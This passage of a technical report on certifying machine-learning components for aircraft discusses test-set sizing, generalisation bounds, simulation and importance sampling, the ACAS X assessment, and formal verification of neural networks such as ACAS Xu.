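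Completeness and representativeness also conflict. Haze accounts for one encounter in ten, so a representative sample would need about 2,990 encounters to include 299 in haze. Deliberately collecting extra encounters in haze and correcting for the excess afterwards needs fewer encounters overall. If the camera misses 3 of 500 encounters in haze and none of 500 in clear air, its raw miss rate is 0.3%. Weighting haze at its true share of one-tenth reduces the estimate to 0.06%. The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how common haze is, which is another reason to set a separate target for each condition.

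### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for the hardest parts of the process. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which makes software for checking networks. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP* (May 2024).

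The team worked on three applications. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' speech and should get no more than 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speed. The second detects dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third uses a neural network to replace the large lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The team tried most methods first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones resembling the applications, and finally on the aviation data.

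Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 references on data quality and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. They found no tool that measured either property directly or isolated any one of the factors. The methods they tested relied on substitutes, such as the variety of the samples or the similarity between two data sets. These helped with tables and images, but the experiments on speech produced nothing useful. They conclude that no method is sufficient alone and that experts have to interpret all the results.

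An authority therefore has no score it could require every applicant to reach. It can ask the camera's developer to use several methods and explain any gap they reveal, but somebody still has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

MLEAP also looked at how developers usually measure performance. An accuracy of 95% means little unless someone examines the errors in the other 5%, and an overall figure for ADIMA would likewise hide its dangerous mistakes. Other common faults were unsuitable ways of dividing the data, models too complex or too simple for the task, and measures that did not reflect what the whole system needed.

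The ACAS Xu data contained far more examples of some answers than of others. The team tried two remedies for this imbalance, but neither clearly improved performance on new data.

The project's recommended procedure has six steps. Developers assess the data, design a model to suit it, and train and evaluate the model. If the model falls short of its targets, they return to the data. They then check performance in the real equipment, and repeat the relevant checks whenever the system's requirements change. This is sound practice, but the trials provide little basis for deciding how much evidence the camera needs. The camera's target of 1 miss in 100 encounters is much stricter than 95% accuracy, and it applies to whole encounters rather than single images.

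### Why generalisation bounds are usually too loose

A network normally performs better on its training data than on new data. The difference is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks developers to give a limit for it:

gap = |error expected on new data − error on training data|

A generalisation bound is a statement that the gap is smaller than some value ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The classical kind depends on the number of training examples, n, and on the VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For a model that answers yes or no, d is the largest number of inputs to which models of that design could give every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the design is, and for deep networks it generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. In the form that EASA quotes,

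gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For a modest network with d equal to one million, the bound is 0.83 with a million training images. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this rules out almost nothing. With 100 million images the bound is 0.23, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 124 billion images. A camera taking ten images a second would need almost 400 years to record that many, and neighbouring images would not be independent.

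The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any distribution of data and for every model that the training could have produced, including those that memorise their training images. Real training seldom produces such a model, but the formula doesn't account for how the training actually went. The 2020 EASA-Daedalean study also concluded, and EASA repeats, that for large networks the bounds are often too wide to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

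Some tighter bounds take account of the training method, the size of the weights or how far engineers can compress the network. MLEAP tested several and found that they could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights even improved as performance on new data got worse. These bounds may therefore help with a small network like the one for ACAS Xu, but they are unlikely to help much with a vision system.

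A held-out test set avoids the problem. Because the developer fixes the model before using the test set, the calculation has to cover only that one model. At confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n independent test examples by less than

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

The formula has no term for the network's size, so about 15,000 test examples bring this margin down to 0.01 at 95% confidence whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. That is more than necessary when errors are rare, because the formula also allows for error rates near one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. If the camera makes no mistakes in the test, the zero-failure formula supports a limit of 0.01 on its error rate with only 299 examples.

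The disadvantage of testing is that it has to start again each time the model is retrained, whereas a bound based on training could also cover the new version. Both methods assume that the data are independent and come from the same conditions the system will meet in service.

### Test-set sizes for the traffic-warning camera

Testing for a miss rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 encounters, and 1 in 500 takes 1,497, assuming the encounters are independent. Relevant encounters happen about once in 100 flight hours, so waiting for 299 of them would take around 30,000 hours. The developer instead arranges for a second aircraft to fly past at planned distances and angles.

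It is natural to fly several passes on each flight, say ten, but these share the same light, windscreen and second aircraft. Correlation measures how alike their outcomes are. At 0, a miss on one pass gives no information about the others, and at 1 all ten succeed or fail together. Statisticians who survey people in households or villages face the same problem, and they multiply the sample size by

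1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation. With ten encounters per flight and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, which raises 299 to about 1,100.

The survey correction is approximate here because it is based on the spread of an estimated percentage, while this test depends on the probability of seeing no misses. The exact number of encounters needed depends on how the misses cluster. If all ten encounters share one outcome on 30% of flights and are independent on the rest, 420 encounters are enough. If misses come three or four at a time on a few bad flights, the camera needs 1,100. The survey correction is therefore close to the worst case for this correlation and seems a reasonable figure to plan with.

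Grouping the passes still saves flights, since 1,100 encounters take 110 flights and separate encounters would take 299. Finding the correlation is harder, because a test without misses gives no direct information about how misses cluster. The developer could use failures from earlier versions of the camera, or compare the distances at which it first detects the other aircraft. If these distances vary much less within a flight than between flights, the encounters in a flight are strongly related. Flights in the same week may also be related.

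Testing each condition separately takes many more encounters. Three visibility bands and four bands for the sun's height make 12 conditions, and showing a miss rate of no more than 1 in 100 in each condition takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 independent encounters.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Encounters needed, all without a miss |
|---|---|
| At most 1 miss in 100, independent encounters | 299 |
| The same, with ten per flight and a correlation of 0.3 | About 1,100 |
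| At most 1 miss in 500, independent encounters | 1,497 |
| At most 1 miss in 100 in each of 12 conditions, independent encounters | 3,588 |

With ten encounters per flight and the same correlation in each condition, the last figure would rise to about 13,300. Demonstrating the miss rate in each of the 576 combinations of the five parameters would take over 170,000 independent encounters. A developer can realistically check that most combinations appear in the data, but can demonstrate a miss rate only for much broader groups of combinations.

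Running twelve tests doesn't lower the overall confidence. If the error rate were above 1 in 100 in any condition, the camera would have less than a 5% chance of passing that condition's test, and so less than a 5% chance of passing all twelve.

The developer runs the opposite risk. A camera that misses only 1 encounter in 1,000 in every condition is ten times better than required, but has only a 3% chance of completing all 3,588 encounters without a miss. It would be wiser for the developer to agree with the authority beforehand that some misses are acceptable. If up to two are allowed per condition, each condition needs 628 encounters, or 7,536 in all, and the same camera would pass about 73% of the time. This requires twice as much flying, but the developer is much less likely to fail with a good product and then be tempted to reinterpret the misses.

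### Faults that make test results too good

Counting images instead of encounters exaggerates the evidence even more if the system divides each image into parts. Cima and colleagues' system divides each 12-megapixel image into 54 squares of 512 by 512 pixels before the network examines them. At one image a second, a single 15-second approach supplies 810 inputs.

If the developer shuffles all the images before splitting them into training and test sets, neighbouring images from the same flight end up in both. The network can then do well on the test by reproducing what it learned about that day's clouds. The usual sign is a sharp drop in performance when engineers divide the data by flight instead. An assessor should also be suspicious of a report that gives the number of images but not the number of flights.

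Labels can be less accurate than the system is required to be. If the people marking the images overlook 1 aircraft in 50, and the camera misses the same ones, the test will show no misses although the true miss rate is 2%, twice the limit. To detect this, the developer can have two people label a sample separately. If they disagree about 3% of the aircraft, their labels can hardly support a claim about a 1% miss rate. Aircraft too faint for either person to see will still be uncounted. A second look at detections scored as false can also reveal real aircraft that the labels omitted. For arranged encounters, satellite positions recorded on both aircraft provide much better labels than people can.

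Repeated use weakens a test set even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the network, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 100, on the same 299 encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no misses. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 64%. Results on the same encounters are partly alike, so the real figure is lower, but still likely to be well above 5%. Cima and colleagues allow tests of several models only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantee no longer holds. An assessor can look for repeated use by comparing the number of test runs in the records with the number of models submitted. If the camera does noticeably worse on a fresh set of flights, that would confirm the suspicion.

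An average over encounters can hide a rare condition, just as an average over flight hours can. If only 15 of 1,497 encounters without a miss had the sun low and directly ahead, those 15 show only that the miss rate in that condition is below about 18%, at 95% confidence. An assessor should ask for the number of encounters in each condition as well as the number of misses, because zero misses in 15 encounters is much weaker evidence than zero misses in 1,500.

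A test set can also share a fault with the training set. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft detector that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a roughly cone-shaped pylon. Testing on more images of aircraft in flight would not have exposed the mistake, because they contain no traffic cones. Engineers can look for such errors by finding which parts of an image most affect the network's answer. If the network reports a helicopter from the pylon alone, they can test the network on other objects of that shape.

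## Evidence from simulation and trials before service

Recorded flights don't show aircraft flying straight at each other until the last moment, because test crews keep a safe gap. That gap changes what the camera records. An aircraft on a collision course stays at almost the same point in the picture and grows, while one that will pass safely drifts across it. If the traffic-warning camera partly relies on that drift, it could do well in every flight trial but badly on actual collision courses, where warnings matter most.

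Simulation can supply these encounters, as well as rare combinations, such as a white glider against cloud in low sun, and conditions that do not exist yet, such as traffic from a new kind of air taxi. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that engineers may have too little data on how a new type of aircraft flies and must then rely on expert knowledge. The accuracy of the simulated traffic then depends on how well the experts predict the way the aircraft will fly.

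### Replay, synthetic images and closed-loop simulation

The simplest method is replay, in which the developer runs a new version of the network on old recordings. Replay uses real images and costs little, so it is a good way to check that retraining hasn't made the network worse. But the recording doesn't change in response to the network's output. If the new version gives a warning that would have made the pilot turn, the later images still come from an aircraft flying straight on.

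Recordings also contain the effects of equipment on board at the time. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, met this problem when it tested ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. Many aircraft in its radar data carried the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend. According to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), its engineers removed the effect of these instructions wherever the data recorded them. Otherwise they would have tested the new system on encounters that the old one had already partly resolved.

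Synthetic sensor data consists of images generated by software, so the developer can place another aircraft at any distance and in any light, and knows exactly where it is. However, the network may respond differently to these images than to real ones. At 1.5 kilometres the other aircraft is only 20 to 50 pixels wide, so a small error in how the software blurs its edges may matter more than an unrealistic landscape.

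In closed-loop simulation, the component's output affects what happens next. In the collision avoidance simulation described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), the software runs the avoidance logic on an encounter, applies a model of the pilot's response, and produces the changed flight paths. The developer can then see whether a warning leads to a safe miss, but only if the pilot model is realistic. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the simulated pilots always obey, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one.

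### How many runs a rare failure takes

If each run fails with probability p, n independent runs produce about np failures. The relative standard error of the estimated failure probability is close to 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. For p = 10⁻⁶, that means 100 million runs, and the estimate will be within 10% of the true value about two-thirds of the time. To be within 10% about 95% of the time, the developer needs about 384 million runs.

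A simulator can shorten the work by leaving out the uneventful hours. If a relevant encounter occurs once per 100 flight hours and takes little more than a minute to simulate, running only the encounters cuts simulation time by a factor of about 5,000, though this is still not enough for very rare failures.

Importance sampling saves more by running the dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and then giving each result less weight. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets out the general formula. If a condition x has probability p(x) in service and the tester samples it with probability q(x), the estimate from N runs is

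(1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 involves low sun through haze, and that the camera misses a tenth of these and nothing else. It therefore misses 1 in 10,000 encounters overall. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% takes about a million runs if conditions are sampled as often as they occur in service. The developer instead runs 2,000 simulations, half of them in low sun and haze. Each miss in those conditions is weighted by their frequency in service divided by their frequency in the simulations, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 misses occur, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is still about 10%, with 500 times fewer runs.

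The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the camera also misses 1 in 10,000 ordinary encounters, perhaps because of dark aircraft over woods. The true miss probability is then about 2 in 10,000. The 1,000 ordinary runs have only a 10% chance of including such a miss, so nine times out of ten the estimate is about half the true value. If one does occur, its weight is 0.999/0.5, about 2, and it adds 0.001 to the estimate, making it more than five times the true value. An assessor should ask how the developer chose the conditions to emphasise, and be suspicious if one or two heavily weighted runs dominate the result.

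Researchers on automated driving have worked on this choice for a decade. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied importance sampling to cases where another driver cuts in front of an automated car. It used the cross-entropy method, which runs simulations in batches and shifts each new batch towards the conditions that caused failures in the last. According to *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), early versions concentrated the runs around one kind of danger, while a mixture of distributions can cover several. For the camera, a mixture would need one component for haze and another for woods, and it still wouldn't cover a danger that nobody had found.

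Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to look for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In this method, a reinforcement-learning program controls the random events in a simulator and searches for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions. In ordinary simulation of a development version, a near collision occurred about once in 5,700 encounters, so finding 18 would have taken around 100,000 encounters. Each search runs the simulator many times, so the saving in computing time is much smaller than the ratio of 100,000 encounters to 100 searches.

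The search also doesn't produce a failure probability, and finding no near collision in the other 82 cases doesn't prove that none was possible. It is useful because it gives engineers specific failures to study while they can still change the design. By 2025, according to Katz and colleagues, researchers had extended the method to flight management systems, automated driving and large language models.

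### When a simulator deserves credit

All these methods estimate how often the component fails in the simulator. To apply the result to real flights, the developer has to show how closely the simulator matches them.

The developer should first state what the simulator is for, because the same software may be good for one purpose and useless for another. Simulated images may accurately reproduce how detection gets harder with distance but not how the sun glares off a scratched windscreen. For the traffic-warning camera, the purpose could be to predict whether the warning comes in time in daylight with visibility of at least 5 kilometres.

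Next, the developer runs matched trials. The developer flies real encounters and records the positions of both aircraft, the light and the visibility, then recreates each encounter in the simulator and compares the outcomes. The trials have to cover all the stated conditions, and the developer has to finalize the simulator's settings before they begin. If engineers adjust the settings until the simulator matches these flights, they need new flights to test it.

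The comparison puts a limit on the simulator's error. The simulator either reproduces a real miss or fails to, so

P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + P(real miss that the simulator does not reproduce)

More simulated runs reduce the uncertainty in P(simulated miss) but do not affect the probability that simulation and flight disagree. If simulation and flight agree in all 299 matched encounters, the developer can say with 95% confidence that they disagree in at most 1 encounter in 100. Even a billion simulated encounters without a miss would still support only a limit of 1 in 100 on the miss rate in flight.

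If the camera missed nothing in those 299 real encounters, they would support a limit of 1 in 100 without any simulation. Simulation therefore adds little to the evidence that a system meets a target like the camera's. It is more useful for comparing versions, choosing which encounters to fly, and testing collision courses that nobody can fly safely. The developer cannot run matched trials of real collisions, so has to argue that the simulator is about as accurate for collisions as for the encounters that crews flew.

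Comparing a measured quantity, such as the distance at which the camera first detects the other aircraft, can show where the simulator is consistently too optimistic, which a simple record of hits and misses might not. It could also support a stronger claim if the distribution of the differences were known. For example, if the differences between real and simulated distances followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 metres, real detection would be more than 200 metres later than simulated detection in only about 3 encounters in 100,000. But 299 comparisons can't confirm that the normal distribution still holds for such rare differences, and a dead insect on the camera lens could cause a much larger one.

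### How engineers assessed ACAS X

ACAS X is the best aviation example of a new kind of decision-making logic that gained acceptance through simulation and trials before it had a service record. Whether it counts as machine learning depends on the definition. The FAA attributes the system's risk models to machine learning, but Katz and colleagues describe a table computed by dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from the end of an encounter.

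For vertical manoeuvres, the table covers the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous instruction, and the time left before the aircraft are too close horizontally. Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction. They also assume probabilities for how the other aircraft will accelerate and how long the pilot will take to respond. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works back through every combination of values in the table, calculating the expected penalty for each instruction. In flight, ACAS X looks up these penalties, averages them over the positions the other aircraft might be in, and chooses the instruction with the lowest average penalty.

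The ACAS X table is not machine learning in the usual sense, because no model learned it from examples. However, the air traffic models that engineers used to test the system do involve learning from data. The table also shares one difficulty with a trained network, since no programmer wrote its entries and nobody can trace each one to a requirement. An important difference is that engineers can recalculate the table from its stated assumptions. The neural-network versions of the ACAS Xu tables are machine learning in the usual sense.

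The traffic models, called encounter models, describe how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted its main model to nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The model randomly samples a starting situation, then samples each aircraft's next movement based on its present one. It preserves relationships such as higher aircraft tending to fly faster. Engineers count an encounter as a near collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these is thought to be an actual collision.

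Lee and colleagues reproduce results for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near-collision probability, TCAS | Near-collision probability, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 54% |

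Random error is small in all three. If every encounter in the LLCEM set counted equally, about 1,000 would have ended in a near collision with ACAS Xa, which gives a standard error of about 3%. The choice of encounters matters far more. The near-collision probability for ACAS Xa is about a hundred times higher on the SA01 set than on the LLCEM set, and more runs would not remove that difference. The comparison between ACAS Xa and TCAS is more dependable than either system's probability alone, because an unrealistic encounter affects both systems. The traffic-warning camera has no established system to compare it with.

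To supplement the American results, EUROCONTROL built its own encounter model from over 12 million flight hours of European radar data and used it to generate encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Its engineers checked that the encounters were realistic, and Lincoln Laboratory and the French company Egis Avia analysed samples with independent simulators. If pilots followed their instructions, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS, and it gave about 60% fewer instructions. If one pilot ignored the instructions, ACAS Xa was about 47% safer.

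ACAS Xa performed better overall, but TCAS, the older system, was slightly more effective when both aircraft carried collision avoidance equipment and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa also gave instructions in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters in which ACAS Xa gave no instructions all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety. It judged ACAS Xa acceptable for Europe but asked for monitoring in service, partly because future traffic might contain risks absent from the encounters it had tested.

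That request is sensible, because 30 billion simulated hours contain no more information about real traffic than the 12 million recorded ones. If a dangerous behaviour never occurred in the recorded hours, its true rate could still be as high as once in 4 million hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would occur 7,500 times in 30 billion hours of real flying.

### What the flight tests added

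The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, which it used to correct the simulation tools, get pilots' opinions of the alerts, and find performance problems. The tests couldn't directly confirm the simulated near-collision probability on the LLCEM set. Even if the encounters had been a representative sample, and simulation and flight had agreed in all of them, the results would have supported only the claim that the two disagree in at most about 1.1% of encounters, a rate some 60 times that probability. Katz and colleagues say that such tests are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

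Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic across the United States. These flights led to changes in the alerts about nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. The assessment relied on simulation for rare events and on flights to check for anything that could make the simulation wrong. This division seems right, but it depended on inputs that engineers can describe with a few numbers. A camera image has millions of pixels, so a simulator that produces such images can be wrong in many more ways.

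RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In May 2023, aircraft equipped with it still could not use most European airspace because the rules named only TCAS (EASA, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04*, 2023). The proposal to admit ACAS Xa relied on revised logic that engineers had validated for Europe. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists both ACAS Xa and TCAS as meeting the European requirement.

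### Running the component silently

The developer of the traffic-warning camera can also collect evidence from ordinary flights with little risk. In silent running, the camera works normally but records its warnings instead of sending them to the pilot. The aircraft also carries an existing traffic receiver, which picks up the positions that other aircraft transmit. After each flight, engineers compare the camera's warnings with the positions recorded from the receiver.

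Silent running exposes the camera to real vibration, dirty windscreens and weather in their natural proportions, so it is a good way to find conditions missing from the operational design domain. It also measures the rate of false warnings quickly. If the camera gives one false warning per 100 hours, 3,000 hours will produce about 30. Measuring misses takes much longer. Twenty aircraft flying 500 hours a year would need three years to meet 299 relevant encounters.

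The record also has gaps. Some gliders and ultralights carry no transponder, so the comparison won't show when the camera misses one of them. Pilots who see traffic early change course, so many encounters end before the camera would have had to warn. The developer could ask pilots to press a button whenever they see another aircraft. This would give some evidence of whether the pilot and the camera tend to miss the same ones, but 299 encounters would probably include only about three camera misses.

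The main weakness of silent running is that nobody acts on the output, so it can't show whether pilots would understand a warning, turn the wrong way, or start ignoring the system after a few false alarms. Even perfect agreement between the camera and the receiver wouldn't show whether pilots would look outside less. If pilots who have the camera miss 15% of traffic instead of 10%, the camera can miss only 1 aircraft in 150, instead of 1 in 100, and still meet the target, assuming independent misses.

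To find out, the developer has to put pilots in a flight simulator and give only some of them the camera. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 680 independent encounters, and more if each pilot flies several of them. The pilots also need time to get used to the camera, because they may look out carefully on the first day and rely on the camera a month later.

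## Mathematical analysis of the trained network

Flight trials and simulations test a network only on the encounters they include. Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula built from multiplications, additions and a simple function at each neuron. Engineers can use formal verification to analyse this formula and sometimes prove how the network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.

Verifying a formal property means showing that the network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. For a network that advises aircraft to turn, the region might be all encounters with another aircraft straight ahead and closing, and the condition might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict". A verification tool may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition), or run out of time.

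### Bounding a network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, which gives the direction of another aircraft from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Its two neurons are ReLUs, a common type that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. One computes a = max(0, x) and the other b = max(0, −x). The output is y = a + b, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

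The simplest method tracks lower and upper bounds on each value through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their maximums gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The property is still true, because a and b are never both positive, so y never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the neurons separately, as though both could reach 1 for the same x.

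One remedy is to split the region. For x between −1 and 0, a is zero and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting the region.

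A counterexample is therefore evidence that the network is unsafe, but a failed proof is not. If the limit were 0.9, the input x = 1 would be a counterexample.

Splitting creates two cases for each neuron whose input might be positive or negative, so 300 such neurons could create 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach. Practical tools use bounds to rule out most of the combinations without examining them.

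### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known aviation example began in the 2010s with a shortage of computer memory. The raw decision tables for ACAS X take up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the drone version, still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being reduced by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

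Researchers compressed the reduced table into 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values of the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and relative heading, and the two speeds. It scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system picks the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit in roughly 2.3 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

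The networks only approximate the table, so their advice had to be checked. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verification tool for this purpose and used it to check safety properties of the networks. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex first solves the linear equations for the weighted sums and considers whether a neuron is on or off only when necessary. It can often ignore many of the neurons this way, and it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

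The set consists of 186 checks, covering four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Researchers still use the set to compare tools, now with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

Each property concerns one answer from one network, but an encounter involves a series of answers. Suppose a network advises a left turn when the other aircraft is slightly to the right, and a right turn when it is slightly to the left. Neither answer is "clear of conflict", so the property above holds. But if the advice keeps alternating, the aircraft flies almost straight ahead into a collision.

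To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the whole encounter as a closed loop. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran did so for the early ACAS Xu networks in 2022. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in collision. By contrast, Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers proved closed-loop avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

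These results concern research prototypes, and newer tools have overtaken Reluplex. They still matter because they show that a list of true properties may omit the most important one, in this case that the aircraft don't collide.

As with Collins's altitude function, engineers can check the ACAS Xu networks against the table they replace. An earlier study, described by Christensen and colleagues, divided part of the table's range into 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed, and used verification tools to check whether the network's possible answers in each box matched the table. Its two best designs agreed with the table in about 95% and 96% of cases. Christensen and colleagues compared their own networks with the table at every grid point, and the best designs matched it at 97% or more of the points. The grid comparison covers more of the table but proves nothing about inputs between the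 points, while the box method covers every input in each box it checks. With either method, engineers learn where the network is wrong and can arrange for the aircraft to use the table there.

### What tools can verify in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a year with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools and 30 sets. The following examples from 2026 give an idea of the range:

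| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is sensible throughout a range of encounters |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to that of a simpler controller |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Estimate responds reasonably to changed sensor readings |
| Small image transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the answer |
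| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the answer |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how difficult it is to analyse. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change, so the region to analyse is far smaller than if every pixel could change.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the 2026 competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This doesn't mean that engineers could verify 94% of the networks they might want to use. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, but the people who set some of the image problems had removed the easy ones.

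The problem set closest to the traffic-warning camera uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with a core that the organisers describe as much smaller than the original. The tool has to prove that at least one of the network's detections still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. The images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, while each 512-by-512 square in the Daedalean system has about 97 times as many pixels.

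Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, but 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck came second with none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even a record with no errors is limited evidence that a tool is correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, they may find out only when another tool produces a counterexample.

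A developer who wants to rely on a proof therefore needs evidence that the tool is sound. Running two unrelated tools would help. A better long-term solution is for the tool to write out its proof so that a simpler program can check each step. The organisers hope to require this eventually.

Aviation companies have contributed to this work, but mainly through research. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of the properties checked on these networks limit how far the estimate may move when up to 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading changes. Collins considers such checks important for showing that a model has no unintended functions, which is also the aim of innocuity.

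The runway-alignment network shows how much engineers may have to simplify a system before they can analyse it. To use a verification tool called Marabou, its creators reduced each image from 128 by 256 pixels to 8 by 16 by averaging the 16 brightest pixels in each block. Paul and colleagues leave the verification of this reduction to the component that supplies the images. A proof about the network would therefore cover all the small images in a region, but would not show whether the reduction had removed a runway marking.

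*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, evaluates current verification and validation methods for aircraft. It concludes that engineers need better ways to manage uncertainty in trained models. It recommends AI-specific standards and certification processes, and further research on real-time monitoring and how people work with AI. The research predates the two latest competitions, but their results on small and simplified networks give little reason to reject its conclusion.

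### Evidence without operating history

A proof depends on the network's weights, the stated region and the property, not on how long the network has been in service or how often a condition occurs. A new network can therefore have as strong a proof as an old one, and the proof covers a rare combination of inputs as fully as a common one. If the developer retrains the network, the old proof no longer applies, but engineers can run the analysis again without waiting for more flights.

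Proof could also help with the conservative Bayesian method, which becomes much more useful if an assessor has good reason to believe that a component has no faults. For a small network that replaces a table, a proof that the two agree over the whole domain would be a strong reason. However, it would support only the belief that the network matches the table, and the table itself might be wrong.

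### Properties that nobody can state over pixels

The traffic-warning camera has no such table. To prove that it recognises aircraft, engineers would need a formal description of every image that contains an aircraft. An aircraft may appear at many angles, in many colours and against any background. Nobody knows how to write all this as conditions on pixel values, which is why developers train a network on examples instead.

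Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the same point about safety requirements in general. People state them in terms of objects, positions and movements, while a vision network receives pixels.

Researchers therefore often prove a substitute called local robustness. They start with an image whose correct answer they know, and allow each pixel value to change by up to a small amount ε. If the original image has pixel values cᵢ, the region contains every image with values xᵢ such that

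|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

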